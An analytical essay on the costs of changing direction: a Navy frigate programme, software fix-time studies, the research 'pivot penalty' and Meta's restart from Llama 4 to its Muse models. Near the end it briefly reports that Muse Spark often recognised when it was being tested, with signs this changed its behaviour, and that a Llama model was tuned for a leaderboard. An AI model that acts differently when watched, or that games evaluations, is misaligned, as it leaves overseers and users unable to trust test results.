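The Navy modified the Italian ship to fit its own specifications and weapon systems, and gCaptain, a maritime news site, describes the changes as substantial. Changing one system on a warship can easily force changes to others, because they share the ship's space, weight limit, electricity and cooling. A more powerful radar may need a bigger generator, which needs more room and a stronger deck beneath it. A few pieces of new equipment can therefore make a large share of the old drawings obsolete.

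Construction began in August 2022, before the yard had finished the functional design, which sets out how the ship's systems work and fit together. GAO considers a design stable only when the basic and functional design is complete in a 3D model and includes reliable information from suppliers, according to The War Zone's *Navy’s New Constellation Class Frigate Is A Mess*. The yard needs that information because it can't finish designing a compartment until it knows the size of the machine that will go in it. More than a year after construction began, the 3D model was still incomplete.

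In August 2023 the Navy reported that the functional design was 92% complete, but the programme later concluded that the true figure was significantly lower, according to WorkBoat, a trade magazine. We would expect this kind of mistake from the rework cycle, because a percentage of finished drawings includes drawings that will need changes.

The ship also became heavier, and by 2025 it was at least 759 metric tons overweight, according to The War Zone's *Troubled Constellation Frigate Is Now At Least 759 Metric Tons Overweight*. Navies design new ships to carry extra weight so that they can add equipment over the decades the ships will serve. GAO warned that if the design used up that allowance during construction, the Navy might be unable to add capabilities against new threats and might have to retire the ships earlier. This loss of capability wouldn't appear in the construction budget.

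In November 2024 the Navy began asking about a second shipyard. The War Zone pointed out that the weight growth and unstable design were problems beyond those at the first yard. A second yard could have added workers, but they would have built from the same unsettled drawings.

In November 2025 the Navy cancelled four of the frigates and kept the first two. According to Marina Civil's *U.S. Navy and Coast Guard Keep Repeating the Same Costly Shipbuilding Mistake*, delivery had slipped by 36 months, to April 2029, by which time the lead ship will have taken more than six and a half years to build. The design cost was already sunk when the Navy cancelled the ships, so it was no reason to build more, but cancelling them spread that cost over far fewer ships. A hypothetical design cost of $2 billion would add $100 million to the cost of each ship in a class of 20, but $1 billion to each in a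 class of two.

### Is it always wrong to build before the design is finished?

GAO says a yard should finish the design before it starts building, and GAO's Shelby Oakley told Naval Technology that leading builders wait until the design is stable. The Navy began building its Zumwalt-class destroyers with an unfinished design and cut the order from 32 ships to three. The first of the Coast Guard's new Offshore Patrol Cutters was due in June 2023 and has slipped to late 2026 at the earliest. GAO found that a second builder, Austal USA, started the fifth cutter in August 2024, again without a stable design.

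These examples are persuasive evidence that overlapping design and construction is dangerous, but we can't use them to judge how often it succeeds, because auditors and journalists pay more attention to programmes in trouble. CNA, a research organisation that advises the Navy, looked for studies of whether overlap raises costs and found only a few, which were inconclusive. The Manhattan Project built its factories while the bomb designs were still unsettled, and would have finished much later otherwise.

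A break-even calculation helps to explain the difference. Suppose an early start saves 12 months if the design needs no major changes and adds 36 months if it does. Starting early is worthwhile on average only if the chance of a major redesign is below 12 ÷ (12 + 36), or 25%. The Navy may have thought the chance was lower, since it was starting from a ship already in service. But once it had substantially changed the parent design, that ship's record was no longer good evidence that the new design would need no major changes. Groves was much more likely to have to redesign, but he also valued each month saved far more than the Navy had reason to value getting a frigate a month sooner.

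### How much cost growth comes from changes

Two ship programmes are too few to show how common the problem is. RAND's wider survey, *Sources of Weapon System Cost Growth* (2008), used the Pentagon's regular cost reports on 35 mature programmes to sort cost growth by cause. It attributed more than two-thirds of the growth to government decisions. It put growth from changes in the quantity ordered at 22%, from expanded requirements at 13% and from schedule changes at 9%. Growth from errors in estimating costs was 10%.

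These figures are averages of cost growth in which a small programme counts as much as a large one. *Why System Costs Go Sky High* (2008), a news article about the study, treats them as the share of cases that each cause explains, which is a different measure. According to the article, most of the programmes belonged to the Air Force, and they included aircraft, missiles and electronics. The figures are therefore only a rough guide to shipbuilding.

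The RAND figures also don't measure switching cost. If the Air Force orders more aircraft, the programme costs more but the Air Force gets more aircraft. Some added requirements also raise the cost but produce a better product. Cutting an order lowers the total cost but raises the cost of each aircraft, as happened with the B-2 bomber, when the Air Force expected 132 and ended up with 21. The figures show that customers' decisions greatly affect cost, but they don't show how much of the extra money was wasted.

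A later presentation by RAND (2014) makes the largest category, changes in quantity, look less important. All six of the programmes it covered had exceeded their cost limits and changed the quantity they were buying, but the change in quantity was typically a symptom of some other problem. The frigate fits this pattern, because the Navy cut the order after years of trouble with the design. An analyst who saw only the smaller order and the higher price per ship might blame the cut and miss the earlier design problems.

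### Testing the rule that later changes cost more

Many engineers would conclude more simply from both shipyards that the same correction costs more the later it comes. This belief is strongly held in software. In *Are Delayed Issues Harder to Resolve?*, Menzies, Nichols and colleagues (2016) asked professional programmers about eleven supposed laws of their field. The programmers agreed most strongly that errors in requirements are cheapest to fix early and most expensive to fix once the software is in use.

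The belief rested on little evidence. Most citations led back to a 1981 textbook by Barry Boehm, which used data from large systems of the 1970s. Its charts show the cost of a fix rising as much as a hundredfold before delivery. A later paper listed nine sources for the effect, but Menzies and colleagues found that only Boehm's book used real project data. Some of the others were made-up examples.

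They then tested the rule on 171 software projects from 2006 to 2014. Developers had recorded when each defect entered the product, when they removed it, and how long they spent on it. The researchers grouped the defects by the phase in which they arose and compared the time spent per defect at each later phase. If the rule held, a requirements mistake should have taken far longer to fix during final testing than during the first review. The table gives some of the median times in minutes.

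| Where the error arose | First review | Unit testing | Integration testing | System testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requirements | 13 | 10 | 33 | 24 |
| Design | 11 | 11 | 17 | 13 |
| Code | 10 | 12 | 14 | 13 |

Unit testing checks one piece of a program, integration testing checks the pieces together, and system testing checks the whole. Fix times rise somewhat in integration and system testing, but they vary so much within each phase that nearly all the differences could be due to chance. The only statistically clear increase was for planning errors that developers fixed in unit testing, which took 24 minutes instead of 8. Even for the slowest tenth of fixes to requirements errors, the minimum time only tripled, from 42 minutes in the first review to 126 in system testing.

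This is strong evidence against a universal hundredfold rule, but much weaker evidence that delay is harmless. A twofold or threefold rise could still matter to a manager, and the variation in the data could easily hide one. The projects were also small, with a median team of six people and a median length of 61 days, so little work had time to build on an error. The data stop before delivery, and Menzies and colleagues did not separate severe defects from trivial ones. About a quarter of the fixes were to documentation.

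All the teams also used the Team Software Process, a method that relies on frequent reviews and detailed records, and two of the paper's four authors worked for the institute that developed it. Developers on these projects removed 44% of defects before coding began. That discipline may partly explain the flat cost. If so, the result is a reason to copy the reviews rather than to stop worrying about late errors.

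The researchers measured the time it took to correct mistakes, so their results don't show what a change of direction costs. If a navy asks for a different radar, for example, the request may affect hundreds of drawings that were right until then.

Menzies and colleagues suggest that the effect may survive in very large systems. In their example, an aircraft carrier's basic design may be too expensive to change late, while the software for its lifts or radar displays can change freely as long as the connections to the rest of the ship stay fixed. The amount of other work that depends on a part is a better guide to the cost of changing it than timing is. Delay raises the cost mainly because more dependent work accumulates.

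### From ships to models

In an AI model, the data, the network's architecture and the scheme for splitting text into tokens resemble the carrier's hull. They all shape pretraining, and the later stages build on the result, so developers who change one of them late may have to repeat most of the work that follows. An evaluation or a single RL environment is more like the lift software, since a team can usually replace it without changing the rest.

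Errors in training can also stay hidden, as SmolLM3's bug did for a trillion tokens. A laboratory that begins its final run before it has settled the training recipe through small experiments takes the same sort of risk as the Navy did in August 2022.

Rework in AI development differs from rework in shipbuilding. Shipyard workers have to cut out the old steel and weld in the new by hand, with a fresh chance of error each time. An AI team corrects its code or data and runs the training again, which may use a great deal of compute but needs little extra labour. If the team has a checkpoint from before the fault, it loses only the training done since then, so the loss grows in proportion to the time the fault stayed hidden rather than a hundredfold. Once the new version is ready, the developer can copy it to every server, whereas a navy has to refit its ships one at a time.

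Overtime and hiring probably matter less in pretraining, where a few people can run the whole process, than in a shipyard with thousands of workers. They matter more in laboratory work that depends on many people's judgement, such as writing RL environments and checking their scoring rules. A tired or newly transferred researcher can write a faulty scoring rule that nobody notices until a model has trained on it.

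The two industries also differ in who pays. Ingalls worked out the cost of disruption in detail because it hoped to recover the money from the Navy. When an AI laboratory's managers change its priorities, the laboratory itself pays, so it has no claim to file and little reason to add up the hours that other teams lost.

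## What happens to researchers' output when they change topic

Changes of direction are much easier to trace in academic science than in shipyards or AI laboratories, because every paper names its authors and lists the earlier work they used. A large database of papers can therefore show when people moved to a new topic and how their next papers did. In *The Pivot Penalty in Research*, Hill, Yin and colleagues (2025) found that research tends to have less impact the further its authors have moved from their recent work, a pattern they call the pivot penalty. A pivot here is one person's change of topic, which may be much smaller than a change in a whole programme.

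### Measuring how far a researcher has moved

Hill and colleagues give each paper a pivot size between 0 and 1. They count how often the paper cites each journal, then do the same for everything its author published in the previous three years. Each set of counts forms a vector, which is simply a list of numbers. If a is the vector for the earlier work and b the vector for the new paper, then

pivot size = 1 − (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

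To get a · b, we multiply the two counts for each journal and add up the results. The length of a vector, |a|, is the square root of the sum of its squared counts. Suppose the earlier papers cited three journals 80, 60 and 0 times, and the new paper cites them 30, 0 and 40 times. Then a · b is 2,400, the lengths are 100 and 50, and the pivot size is 1 − 2,400/5,000 = 0.52. A paper that cites the same journals in the same proportions as before scores 0, and one that cites none of the earlier journals scores 1. If a paper has several authors, the researchers average the authors' scores. For patents, they use the technology classes of the cited patents instead of journals.

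Three researchers who wrote about COVID-19 in 2020 illustrate the scale. One, who had worked on a related coronavirus in camels and on bat viruses, scored 0.18. Another, who had studied immune responses to HIV and influenza, scored 0.51. The third, who had been modelling crime data before turning to forecasting the epidemic, scored 0.95.

### The size of the penalty

Hill and colleagues' main comparison covers 25.8 million papers from 1970 to 2015 and 1.72 million US patents from 1980 to 2015. They count a paper as a hit if it is in the top 5% by citations for its field and year. Of the papers with the smallest pivots, 7.4% were hits, compared with 2.2% of those with the largest. For patents, the rates were 8.0% and 3.8%.

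Papers with small pivots were also three to seven times as likely as those with large ones to be among the most cited, at every threshold the researchers tried from the top 10% to the top 0.1%. On average, the papers with the smallest pivots got about 30% more citations than was normal for their field and year, while those with the largest got about 55% fewer. Papers with large pivots did combine ideas in unusual ways, but they tended to lack the base of familiar combinations that earlier research had found in most high-impact papers.

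Researchers who move far are also less likely to get their work published. Hill and colleagues followed 1.07 million preprints (papers posted online before a journal accepts them) from 2015 to 2018. Nearly all of those with the smallest pivots were published within five years, but only about two-thirds of those with the largest were. Multiplying that share by the 2.2% hit rate gives a preprint in the latter group about a 1.5% chance of becoming a hit. The paper's supplement describes this reduction as two-thirds, but its formula gives one-third.

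Among 802,000 patents held by listed companies, those with larger pivots had substantially lower estimated market value, which might matter more to a firm than citations. The estimate is based on how the owner's share price moved on the day the patent was issued. Papers with large pivots were also less likely to be cited in later patents, so the penalty extends to practical use.

The penalty for changing topic has grown over time in 88% of the 153 scientific fields and 76% of the 127 patent classes that Hill and colleagues examined. A plausible reason is that newcomers to each specialty now have more to learn, though the trend alone can't establish that.

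### How much of the penalty is due to the move?

Like programmes that change direction, researchers who change topic may already have been in trouble, or they may be less established than those who stay. Hill and colleagues therefore compared papers by the same person, which removes the effect of fixed differences between people. The table shows how much the chance of a hit falls as pivot size goes from 0 to 1, based on 3.7 million observations from 2005 to 2010.

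| Papers compared | Fall in the chance of a hit (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Papers by different researchers | 7.5 |
| Papers by the same researcher | 4.1 |
| Papers by the same researcher in the same journal | 3.1 |

Comparing researchers only with themselves reduces the penalty by 45%, and by about a third in a separate sample from 2010. A good part of the gap therefore comes from differences between researchers who change topic and those who don't. Comparing papers within the same journal helps separate reputation from quality, because those papers have passed similar editors and reached similar readers. This shrinks the penalty again, which suggests that researchers who are not known in a field have some trouble getting into its best journals, but most of the penalty remains.

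Even a comparison within one career can mislead, since people may change topic just when they run out of good ideas. The researchers therefore looked for moves prompted by someone else's mistake. They took 13,455 papers that journals had retracted as unreliable and followed scientists who had cited those papers but hadn't written them. A retraction gives such scientists a reason to leave that line of work. The comparison group had cited other papers from the same journals and years, and had published at a similar rate.

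After a retraction, the 18,505 scientists who had cited the withdrawn paper more than once increased their pivot size by 0.037 relative to the comparison group, and their hit rate fell by 0.7 percentage points. Among those who had cited it at least once, pivot size rose by 0.025 and hit rate fell by 0.4 points. The effect was larger for scientists who had relied more heavily on the withdrawn work, as we would expect if the moves caused the fall in hit rate.

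This is good evidence that being pushed off a topic harms later work, but weaker evidence of how large the harm is. Dividing the fall in hits by the increase in pivot size gives a loss of 16 to 19 percentage points for a full pivot, about four times the estimate from comparing people with themselves. The division is valid only if a retraction harms later papers solely by making people move. A retraction may also set them back by months or reduce interest in the whole area. The estimate could also be larger because forced moves turn out worse than chosen ones.

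A smaller test shows that dividing the fall in hit rate by the size of the move can give unreliable estimates. In 2015 a large project tried to repeat the findings of 100 psychology papers from 2008, and 64 of them failed to replicate. Hill and colleagues followed 843 researchers who had repeatedly cited those 64 papers. These researchers moved slightly further from their earlier work, by 0.014 on the pivot scale, and their hit rate fell by 1.5 percentage points. Dividing the fall by the move implies that a full pivot would lower the chance of a hit by 112 percentage points, which is impossible. The estimate is very imprecise, and it extends a very small move to the whole scale.

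COVID-19 was the opposite kind of shock, because it drew people towards a new topic while their old one was still sound. It affected all of science at once, which left no untouched group for a natural experiment. The researchers instead compared people's COVID papers with their other papers from 2020, judging each by how often its journal had published hits. Papers further from their authors' earlier work still did worse, though this pattern appeared in about 60% of fields for COVID papers, compared with about 90% for other papers that year. The penalty can therefore persist when a topic is urgent and popular, but the comparison adds little evidence about its cause.

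### Teams and grants

Many scientists responded to the pandemic by finding collaborators. COVID papers had 1.5 more authors (28%) than was typical for their field, and unusually many of them hadn't worked together before. Large teams and teams with new members tended to have more impact, but within each group, papers with larger pivots still had less. The same was true at every career stage, including the first three years.

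The penalty also appeared whether or not a paper had a grant. Grant-funded work mostly involved small pivots, probably because a grant commits a scientist to a particular plan. At every pivot size, COVID papers were less likely than others to acknowledge a grant. The penalty was still substantial after the researchers controlled for team size, new collaborators, funding, age and earlier impact together.

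These comparisons don't show that help is useless. A scientist who recruits an expert for a difficult move may do much better than she would have alone, but still worse than she would have on her old topic. Collaborators and grants were also not assigned at random. Scientists facing the hardest moves may have looked for the most help, which would make the help look less effective than it was.

### What it takes to move a scientist

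If changing topic sets scientists back, a funder who wants work on a new topic presumably has to pay them to do it. In *The Elasticity of Science*, Myers (2020) examined how much funding this takes at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the world's largest funder of biomedical research. The NIH lets many scientists propose their own topics, but it also issues calls for proposals on specific topics, such as brain tumours in children, and usually sets aside $2–3 million for each call.

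Myers compared each scientist's earlier publications with the aims of each funding call and looked at who applied. A scientist who passes up a well-funded call only slightly outside her field shows that even a small change has drawbacks for her. According to the American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020), applicants responded to money, but similarity to their existing work mattered far more. Being in the top 1% for similarity had roughly 100 times the effect of being at the 80th percentile.

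The published abstract concludes that even a small change of topic takes "a substantial amount of funding in expectation", but it gives no figure. The figures people often quote come from earlier versions. Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018) reproduces a draft abstract in which a change of one standard deviation, which Myers called qualitatively small, needed four times the funding, or an extra $1 million a year. *Scientist led or mission oriented* (Myers, 2019) put the cost of a 30% change at roughly $4 million. The two sources measure change in different units, and neither can replace the published estimate.

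The grant money needed to persuade a scientist to change topic would not measure the cost of switching alone, since most of a grant pays for research that the funder wants. The smallest grant she would accept also depends on how much she likes her present topic and on the chance that her application will fail.

Myers tested whether NIH funding changed what people studied by comparing applicants whose proposals were equally good but whose chances of winning differed because of unrelated budget limits. The winners published more than the losers, and their papers were closer to the aims of the call for proposals. Both effects faded after four to five years, so a funder who wants a lasting change may have to keep paying for it.

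Even so, the published article found that the extra cost of targeted grants may be more than offset because more productive scientists pursue them. The 2018 draft had concluded that the costs and benefits of directed and undirected research were about equal. The gain comes from who applies, so it is a reason to issue targeted calls, but it is not evidence about whether changing topic has become any easier for the scientists who do it.

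Job security may matter as much as the size of the grant. In *Money, Time, and Grant Design*, Myers and Tham (2023) offered a representative sample of American academics hypothetical grants with randomly varied terms. Longer grants made only tenured professors more willing to take risks. Researchers whose contracts may end before new work produces results have good reason to stay with a topic they know. Myers also pointed out that virtually no major funder pays scientists just to change their focus. Funders expect papers from the start, so scientists have to learn the new topic while producing them.

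### Changing discipline before a PhD

Students have less expertise to leave behind than established scientists, so changing subject early should set them back less. Xiang, David and colleagues (2026), in *The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots*, tested this with 171,347 applications to PhD programmes at a large American public university between 2013 and 2023. In 38.5% of them, the applicant's previous degree was in a different subject from the programme.

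The researchers measured the distance between two subjects by how much the wording of their research abstracts differs. The average move between subjects scored 0.305, about the distance from physics to astronomy. A move of that size reduced the chance of admission by 0.8 percentage points from a base of 15%, about the same effect as an undergraduate grade average 0.06 points lower on a four-point scale.

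Students who had changed discipline also took longer to finish. At any given time, those who had made a move of average size were graduating at a rate 10.7% lower than students who had stayed in their subject. This doesn't mean their degrees took 10.7% longer, because hardly anyone finishes a PhD in the early years, so a lower rate then makes little difference. The data are compatible with a reduction in the graduation rate of anywhere from about 1% to 19%.

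Once enrolled, the movers published about as much as their peers and received similar numbers of citations. They were no more likely to be among the most successful students in their year, so there was no sign that moving is a risky strategy that pays off for a few. They seem to have lost mainly transition time. PhD students have years of teaching and supervision to help them catch up, which may explain the difference from the established scientists in Hill and colleagues' data, who mostly had to teach themselves.

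The similar publication records may understate the penalty for changing discipline. Admissions committees turned away many of the applicants who had moved, and if they chose well, those they admitted were unusually capable. The researchers also assumed that the 28.4% of enrolled students they couldn't find in the publication database had published nothing. If the database missed papers, a difference between the two groups would be harder to detect. Xiang and colleagues do not claim that changing discipline caused the slower graduation, since students with weaker ties to any subject might be more likely both to move and to leave.

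A reference from someone who published in the new field appeared to remove about three-quarters of the admissions penalty. The effect was statistically significant on two of the study's three measures of distance, but not on the main one.

### What citations leave out

An organisation changes direction to get something it needs, such as a vaccine or a secure network, rather than to be cited. An adequate result on that problem can be worth more to it than an excellent result on another. On the raw hit rates of 7.4% for the old topic and 2.2% after a far move, the move would be worthwhile if a hit on the new topic were worth more than about 3.4 times a hit on the old one. Using the 4.1-point fall within one person's work instead gives a hit rate of 3.3% after the move, which lowers the threshold to about 2.2 times. A move easily meets either threshold for a scientist whose old topic rested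 on a false result, because further work there may be worth nothing.

The penalty also falls mainly on the first work after a move. Pivot size compares each paper with the author's previous three years of work, so someone who stays on the new topic soon scores close to zero again. The figures therefore don't show whether people who move eventually become as productive as they were before. A few poor papers at the start may matter little to a programme that expects to spend ten years on its new direction.

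Some of the benefit of a move goes to other people. Xiang and colleagues give the example of physicists who turned to biology and helped to launch molecular biology. Citations capture part of this benefit, since those who follow a pioneer usually cite her. But her own papers get little of the credit if her method becomes so standard that people stop citing its source, or if students she trained do the important work. The studies measure the loss to the person who moves, and a field could still gain from moves that are bad for most of the people making them. According to Academica's *We must address the “pivot penalty” that affects researchers exploring new fields*, the editors of *Nature* responded to Hill and colleagues' findings by arguing that science should encourage and reward people who explore new fields.

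### From individual scientists to an AI laboratory

None of these studies followed staff inside an AI laboratory. The patent data come closest, because companies often assign inventors to a topic. Hill and colleagues think this may explain why inventors' pivots tend to be either very small or very large, since managers tell a group either to stay in its present area or to enter a new one. The hit rate for patents still fell by about half between the smallest pivots and the largest, so a company's resources don't seem to remove the penalty.

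The evidence on computing is harder to interpret. In three small subfields, including distributed computing and computer hardware, papers with larger pivots did slightly better. The larger computing fields showed the usual penalty. Hill and colleagues suspect a flaw in the measure, because computer scientists publish heavily at conferences and the databases treat each year's proceedings as a new journal. A researcher who cites the same conference every year can appear to have changed topic. AI researchers also rely on conferences, so pivot sizes may be less reliable for their papers than for those in fields such as biology.

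A laboratory that moves a whole team avoids some of the difficulties an academic faces when she changes field. An academic's reputation among editors and reviewers doesn't follow her into the new field, but a reassigned employee's colleagues can use her work without waiting for a journal to accept it. The employee also keeps her salary while she learns. Her team may keep the same code for launching training runs, the same processors and the same people to ask for help, which all raise carry-over. A team that moves from one stage of training to another might be closer to the virologist, who scored 0.18, than to the crime modeller, who scored 0.95.

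Shared tools help much less with judgement. A researcher who has spent years on pretraining may know from experience which odd results matter, but have no such instinct about network security. Having to relearn this judgement is probably the part of the academic penalty that applies best to AI programmes. Moving a team together could make it worse, because everyone becomes a beginner at the same time. The academic results on new collaborators suggest that adding people who already know the new topic would reduce the penalty but not remove it.

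An employer can also order a change of topic that a funder would have to pay for, as Anthropic did when it reassigned researchers in 2026. Employees can still be reluctant to move, as Myers observed of scientists at the NIH. Those scientists could ignore a funding call they disliked and continue their own work, but an employee who dislikes her new assignment may look for another employer, and the laboratory then loses her experience on the old topic as well.

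## Meta's restart after Llama 4

An organisation can avoid some of the penalty for changing topic by hiring people who already work on the new one. Meta did this on a very large scale in 2025. Its Llama 4 models disappointed in April, and less than three months later it formed a new laboratory around researchers hired from rival companies. The laboratory released Muse Spark, the first of a new family of models, in April 2026.

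### What went wrong with Llama 4

Meta's *The Llama 4 herd* (2025) announced three models. Meta released the two smaller ones, Scout and Maverick, with open weights, so anyone could download their parameters and adapt them. The third, Behemoth, had nearly two trillion parameters and was still training. All three were mixture-of-experts models, which use only a fraction of their parameters for each token. Maverick used 17 billion of its 400 billion, and Behemoth used 288 billion.

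Maverick at first did well on LMArena, a leaderboard where people vote between chatbots' answers. The score came from what Meta called an experimental chat version, not the model people could download. According to Dow Jones' *Meta Is Delaying the Rollout of Its Flagship AI Model* (2025), Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, acknowledged that the company had optimised this version for the leaderboard. Meta also lacked a reasoning model, which is trained to work through a problem before answering, while OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and two Chinese companies each had one.

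Behemoth was in more serious trouble. Meta had planned to release it in April 2025, moved the date to June, and then postponed it until autumn or later. Its engineers were struggling to improve it, and some staff doubted it was enough of an advance to justify a release. Senior executives blamed the team that had built Llama 4.

Meta finished training Behemoth, according to a New York Times report summarised in BusinessGhana's *Meta built its AI reputation on openness*. The model's results in internal tests were underwhelming, and testing reportedly stopped when the new laboratory opened. In the technical notes *Llama 4*, Lockwood concludes that Meta aborted the model because it performed poorly.

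We can estimate how much compute this wasted. A common rule of thumb is that training takes about six calculations per active parameter per token. Meta gave the size of its training data as more than 30 trillion tokens, which implies

6 × 288 billion × 30 trillion ≈ 5.2 × 10²⁵ calculations

Meta trained Behemoth on 32,000 processors, each doing 390 trillion calculations a second. At that speed, pretraining would take about 48 days, or 37 million processor-hours, and cost about $110 million at an assumed $3 per processor-hour. The full cost was higher, because this estimate excludes experiments, failed runs, reinforcement learning and salaries. But even several times $110 million would be small compared with what Meta then spent on replacing the programme.

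Some of Behemoth's value carried over because Meta had already used it to train the smaller models through distillation, in which a small model learns to match the probabilities that a larger one gives to each possible next token. Meta reported that this substantially improved Maverick, although the improvement was worth less once Maverick had disappointed too.

### The new laboratory

On 30 June 2025 Zuckerberg told staff in a memo that he was putting Meta's AI research and product teams into one organisation, Meta Superintelligence Labs (Fortune, 2025). Alexandr Wang, co-founder of the data-labelling company Scale AI, would lead it with Nat Friedman, the former head of GitHub. To bring Wang in, Meta had paid $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale AI.

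The memo named eleven new researchers, seven of whom had worked on OpenAI's models. One had pioneered reinforcement learning on chains of thought, the step-by-step text that a reasoning model writes before its answer. Another had led pretraining for Google's Gemini. The move required little change of direction from these researchers, who were going to do at Meta what they had done elsewhere. Meta paid for their experience instead of waiting for its own staff to gain it. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said Meta was offering signing bonuses of up to $100 million, but he was not a neutral source, since OpenAI was losing staff to Meta.

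Zuckerberg wrote that Meta would continue with Llama 4.1 and 4.2 while a small group began research "in parallel" on a new generation, which he hoped would reach the frontier in the next year or so. Los Alamos had also pursued an alternative in parallel, but its implosion group was at work long before the plutonium gun failed. Meta set up its new group after Behemoth had missed two release dates, so the group had produced nothing that Meta could fall back on.

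Meta did not release the Llama updates in the following months either. *Life After Llama*, an article on the Muse Spark launch, describes that model as Meta's first in a year. The new line of models, which began alongside Llama, had replaced it.

After the memo, Wang reshuffled the division of thousands of engineers and scientists again in August 2025 (Fortune, 2025). In October Meta cut about 600 jobs from the laboratory's research, product and infrastructure teams but spared the small group building the new models. People probably lost working time in each round while they waited to learn what they would be doing and for whom.

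Meta had been losing experienced staff well before the restart. By May 2025, 11 of the original Llama paper's 14 authors had left, according to Dow Jones, and a different team had built the later versions. Those departures may help explain why Llama 4 struggled, but the restart didn't cause them.

### What Meta rebuilt and what it kept

The new laboratory spent nine months rebuilding its pretraining methods, including model architecture, optimisation and data selection. According to Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026), the new methods can match Llama 4 Maverick's capabilities with less than a tenth of the compute.

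To get this figure, Meta's researchers trained a series of small models with the new recipe and fitted a scaling law, a curve relating compute to performance. They then compared the compute each recipe needed to reach a given level of performance. This is a sensible way to separate the quality of a recipe from the size of the training run. But the claim is Meta's own, and the baseline was a model widely regarded as a disappointment. Training methods also improve across the industry every year. If a typical competitor's recipe had become three times as efficient over the same period, Meta's tenfold gain would be only about a 3.3-fold gain relative to that competitor.

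Meta had made a similar claim when it announced Llama 4. It said that a new reinforcement learning system, built for Behemoth, had improved training efficiency roughly tenfold, but Behemoth was still not good enough to release.

Meta rebuilt its reinforcement learning (RL) too. Large RL runs are often unstable, but Meta reported that with the new system, Muse Spark improved steadily both in how often it solved a task on one attempt and in how often it succeeded at least once in sixteen attempts. The second figure matters because a model can become more reliable by repeating one approach and abandoning the others, which would stop it from solving new tasks. Meta also found that accuracy improved on tasks the model had not trained on. During training it penalised the model for long reasoning, to keep down the cost of serving answers to billions of people.

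Meta also changed the order of work. With Llama 4, it had publicly promoted its largest model before finishing it, and had to overhaul the post-training recipe to cope with the model's size. With Muse, it started with a smaller model and planned to validate each generation before building a larger one, according to Channel Post MEA's *Meta Launches Muse Spark to Supercharge Meta AI Performance*. This reduces the risk of discovering a basic fault only in the most expensive run. It also makes the first release less impressive, and Meta admitted that Muse Spark was behind in coding and long autonomous tasks.

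Meta kept almost all of its buildings, processors and customers. The same data centres can train Muse or Llama models. Zuckerberg wrote in his memo that the Meta AI assistant had more than a billion monthly users, and Meta put Muse Spark into the assistant's app and website on the day it announced the model. A start-up with an equally good model would have had to find those users first. Meta also kept some general design choices. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) describes a model that uses only some of its parameters at a time (42 billion of 816 billion) and was designed from the start to handle images as well as text. The Llama 4 models shared both features, but so did many other developers' models, so Meta may have been following common practice as much as building on Llama.

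### The change on open weights

In April 2025, Meta still argued that openness was good for developers, Meta and the world. By July, senior members of the new laboratory had discussed dropping Behemoth in favour of a closed model. A spokesperson said Meta's position on open source was unchanged. At the end of that month, however, Nolan (2025) reported in *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be 'careful about what we choose to open-source'* that Zuckerberg had cited the risks of superintelligence as a reason for more caution about open-sourcing.

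Meta released Muse Spark as a closed model. Safety may have been part of the reason, but Meta also had a commercial one. Competitors could study and build on Llama, as Qwen's developers had. Meta had just spent billions on a better recipe, so it had more to lose by publishing the result.

Meta has continued to release the weights of some models. Zuckerberg said at the launch that the Muse family would include new open models, according to Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026). In August 2026 Meta introduced Muse Glimmer and promised to release its weights, Sunil reported in *Meta to release new AI model's weights* (2026). Muse Spark Open followed on 15 October, three days after Meta announced a more capable closed model, Muse Wonder. Meta's policy now seems to be to keep its leading model closed and release the weights of smaller or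 earlier ones.

Meta's change of direction also created work for outside developers. Those who had adapted Llama for their own products could keep using the copies they had downloaded, but there was no better Llama to move to, so anyone who wanted a newer open model had to switch to another model family and repeat their fine-tuning. Many of the strongest alternatives were Chinese. According to AFP's *Meta Unveils New Open-Weight AI Model To Rival Chinese Competition* (2026), Chinese companies had come to dominate open-weight models over the previous couple of years, so Meta's change can't explain all of their lead. Meta's accounts don't include the developers' extra work, although it may make them slower to rely on the company again.

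### The delay of Muse

In September 2026 Meta launched a personal agent, also called Muse, that carries out everyday tasks for its users. Zuckerberg wrote on 15 September that the company had delayed it "for several months to focus on safety and security". ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026) calls Muse a model, but the product Meta launched that month was the agent. The distinction matters because Meta kept developing and releasing models while the agent was delayed. In July it released Muse Spark 1.1, which Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark 1.1* credits with major gains in coding and computer use. Meta lost some months of use and revenue from one product, which was much less disruptive than halting training, as OpenAI did that summer.

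An agent with access to someone's messages and calendar can do more harm than a chatbot, so a higher standard for it was reasonable. Meta had been more willing to release Muse Spark itself. Before that launch, Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, found that Muse Spark recognised when it was being tested more often than any other model Apollo had examined. Meta found early signs that this affected the model's behaviour in a few tests, but decided not to delay the release because of it.

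Zuckerberg gave no original launch date for the agent and did not describe what the company fixed. He mentioned the delay while arguing that each laboratory could set a safe pace for itself, in reply to rivals who wanted the industry to slow down together. Attributing the whole delay to safety helped his argument, but ordinary technical problems may also have contributed.

### How long the restart took

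The time lost depends on which models count as competitive. Llama 3.1, released in July 2024, was close to the best closed models at the time. Muse Spark led on some health and image tests, while Muse Wonder was the first model in the new family that Meta presented as matching the leaders in coding too. The table shows roughly how many months passed between each starting point and those two releases.

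| Starting point | To Muse Spark, 8 April 2026 | To Muse Wonder, 12 October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, July 2024 | 21 | 27 |
| Llama 4, 5 April 2025 | 12 | 18 |
| Zuckerberg's memo, 30 June 2025 | 9 | 15 |

About eleven months of the longest gap came before the restart, so that part of the delay resulted from the failure of the old programme. Most of the remaining time went into building new models, which Meta would have had to do anyway. Llama 4 had come out about a year after Llama 3, so a further year to Muse Spark was not unusually slow. But Meta released several improved versions of Llama 3 before Llama 4, and no improved versions of Llama 4 before Muse Spark.

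Zuckerberg had hoped to reach the frontier in "the next year or so". He met that target if Muse Spark counts as reaching the frontier, and missed it by about three months if only Muse Wonder does. Meta's later posts make the pace look slightly faster. *Muse Wonder* (2026) dates the start of the overhaul to fourteen months earlier, which would be August 2025, six weeks after the memo.

### How much better the models became

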